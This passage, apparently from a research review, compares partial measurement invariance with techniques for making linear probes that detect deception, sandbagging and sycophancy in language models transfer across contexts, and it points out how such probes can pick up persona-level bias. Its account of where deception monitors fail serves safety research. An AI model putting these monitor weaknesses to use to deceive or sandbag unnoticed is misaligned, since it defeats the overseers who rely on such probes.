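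Like partial invariance, CARE lets part of the measurement differ between contexts and compares cases using the part that stays the same. Karlekar and colleagues also have a rough counterpart to testing whether loadings are equal. They give each case the residual from the wrong context and measure how much accuracy falls. In simulations, this swap barely changed accuracy when only a shared direction determined the labels, but lowered it substantially when the contexts had conflicting directions.

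However, the residuals behave differently from freed parameters. The average of r_g·x over all the requests in a context is a constant, so it acts as a separate intercept for that context. A free intercept absorbs bias in a partial-invariance model, but here it can add bias. In training, 95% of the framed requests were harmful, so raising all their readings improved the predictions. Here again, predicting well can conflict with measuring the same way in every context. The added bias would explain why adding the residual made the probe better in the first row of the table and much worse in the other two.

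CARE also depends on labels that mean the same thing in every context and so serve as anchors. For example, a request for help with a crime is harmful however someone phrases it. Preference probes have no such labels, because each persona's utilities have their own arbitrary zero point.

Yoo and Skapars come closer to choosing anchors on substantive grounds. They found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, and had a language model describe each one and rate how likely it was to matter for deception in other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 top-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the directions with labelled sandbagging cases raised the sandbagging score to 0.832, so a good set of directions existed, but the descriptions only partly identified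 it. Restricting the probe to the directions it already relied on most did not improve transfer.

### An axis built from several harmful personas

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* fits probes along the main directions in which personas' average activations differ. For deception, it prompts Llama 3.2-3B to play eight characters who mislead by omission, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. For sycophancy, it uses five sycophantic characters and five non-sycophantic ones. It also combines the two sets into a single harm axis, with 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters.

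With only the first three directions, transfer improved for most pairs of training and test datasets. On a mixture of five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the combined axis helped most where ordinary probes transferred worst. Some probes got worse at classifying new cases from their own training dataset, which is acceptable if the lost accuracy came from quirks of that dataset. Adding personas didn't always help. The evidence comes from two small models.

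This method keeps the directions along which the groups differ most, whereas partial invariance relies on the indicators that work the same way across groups. If a probe's weights point along the difference between a spin doctor's average activations and a fact-checker's, switching from one persona to the other shifts every reading. An honest answer from the spin doctor may well get a higher reading than one from the fact-checker.

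That could be useful for detecting whether a harmful character is active. But it is intercept bias if the goal is to tell whether a particular answer is a lie, and the study's AUROCs could easily miss it because they are computed within each dataset. A direct check would be to have both characters truthfully state the same simple facts and compare the average readings.
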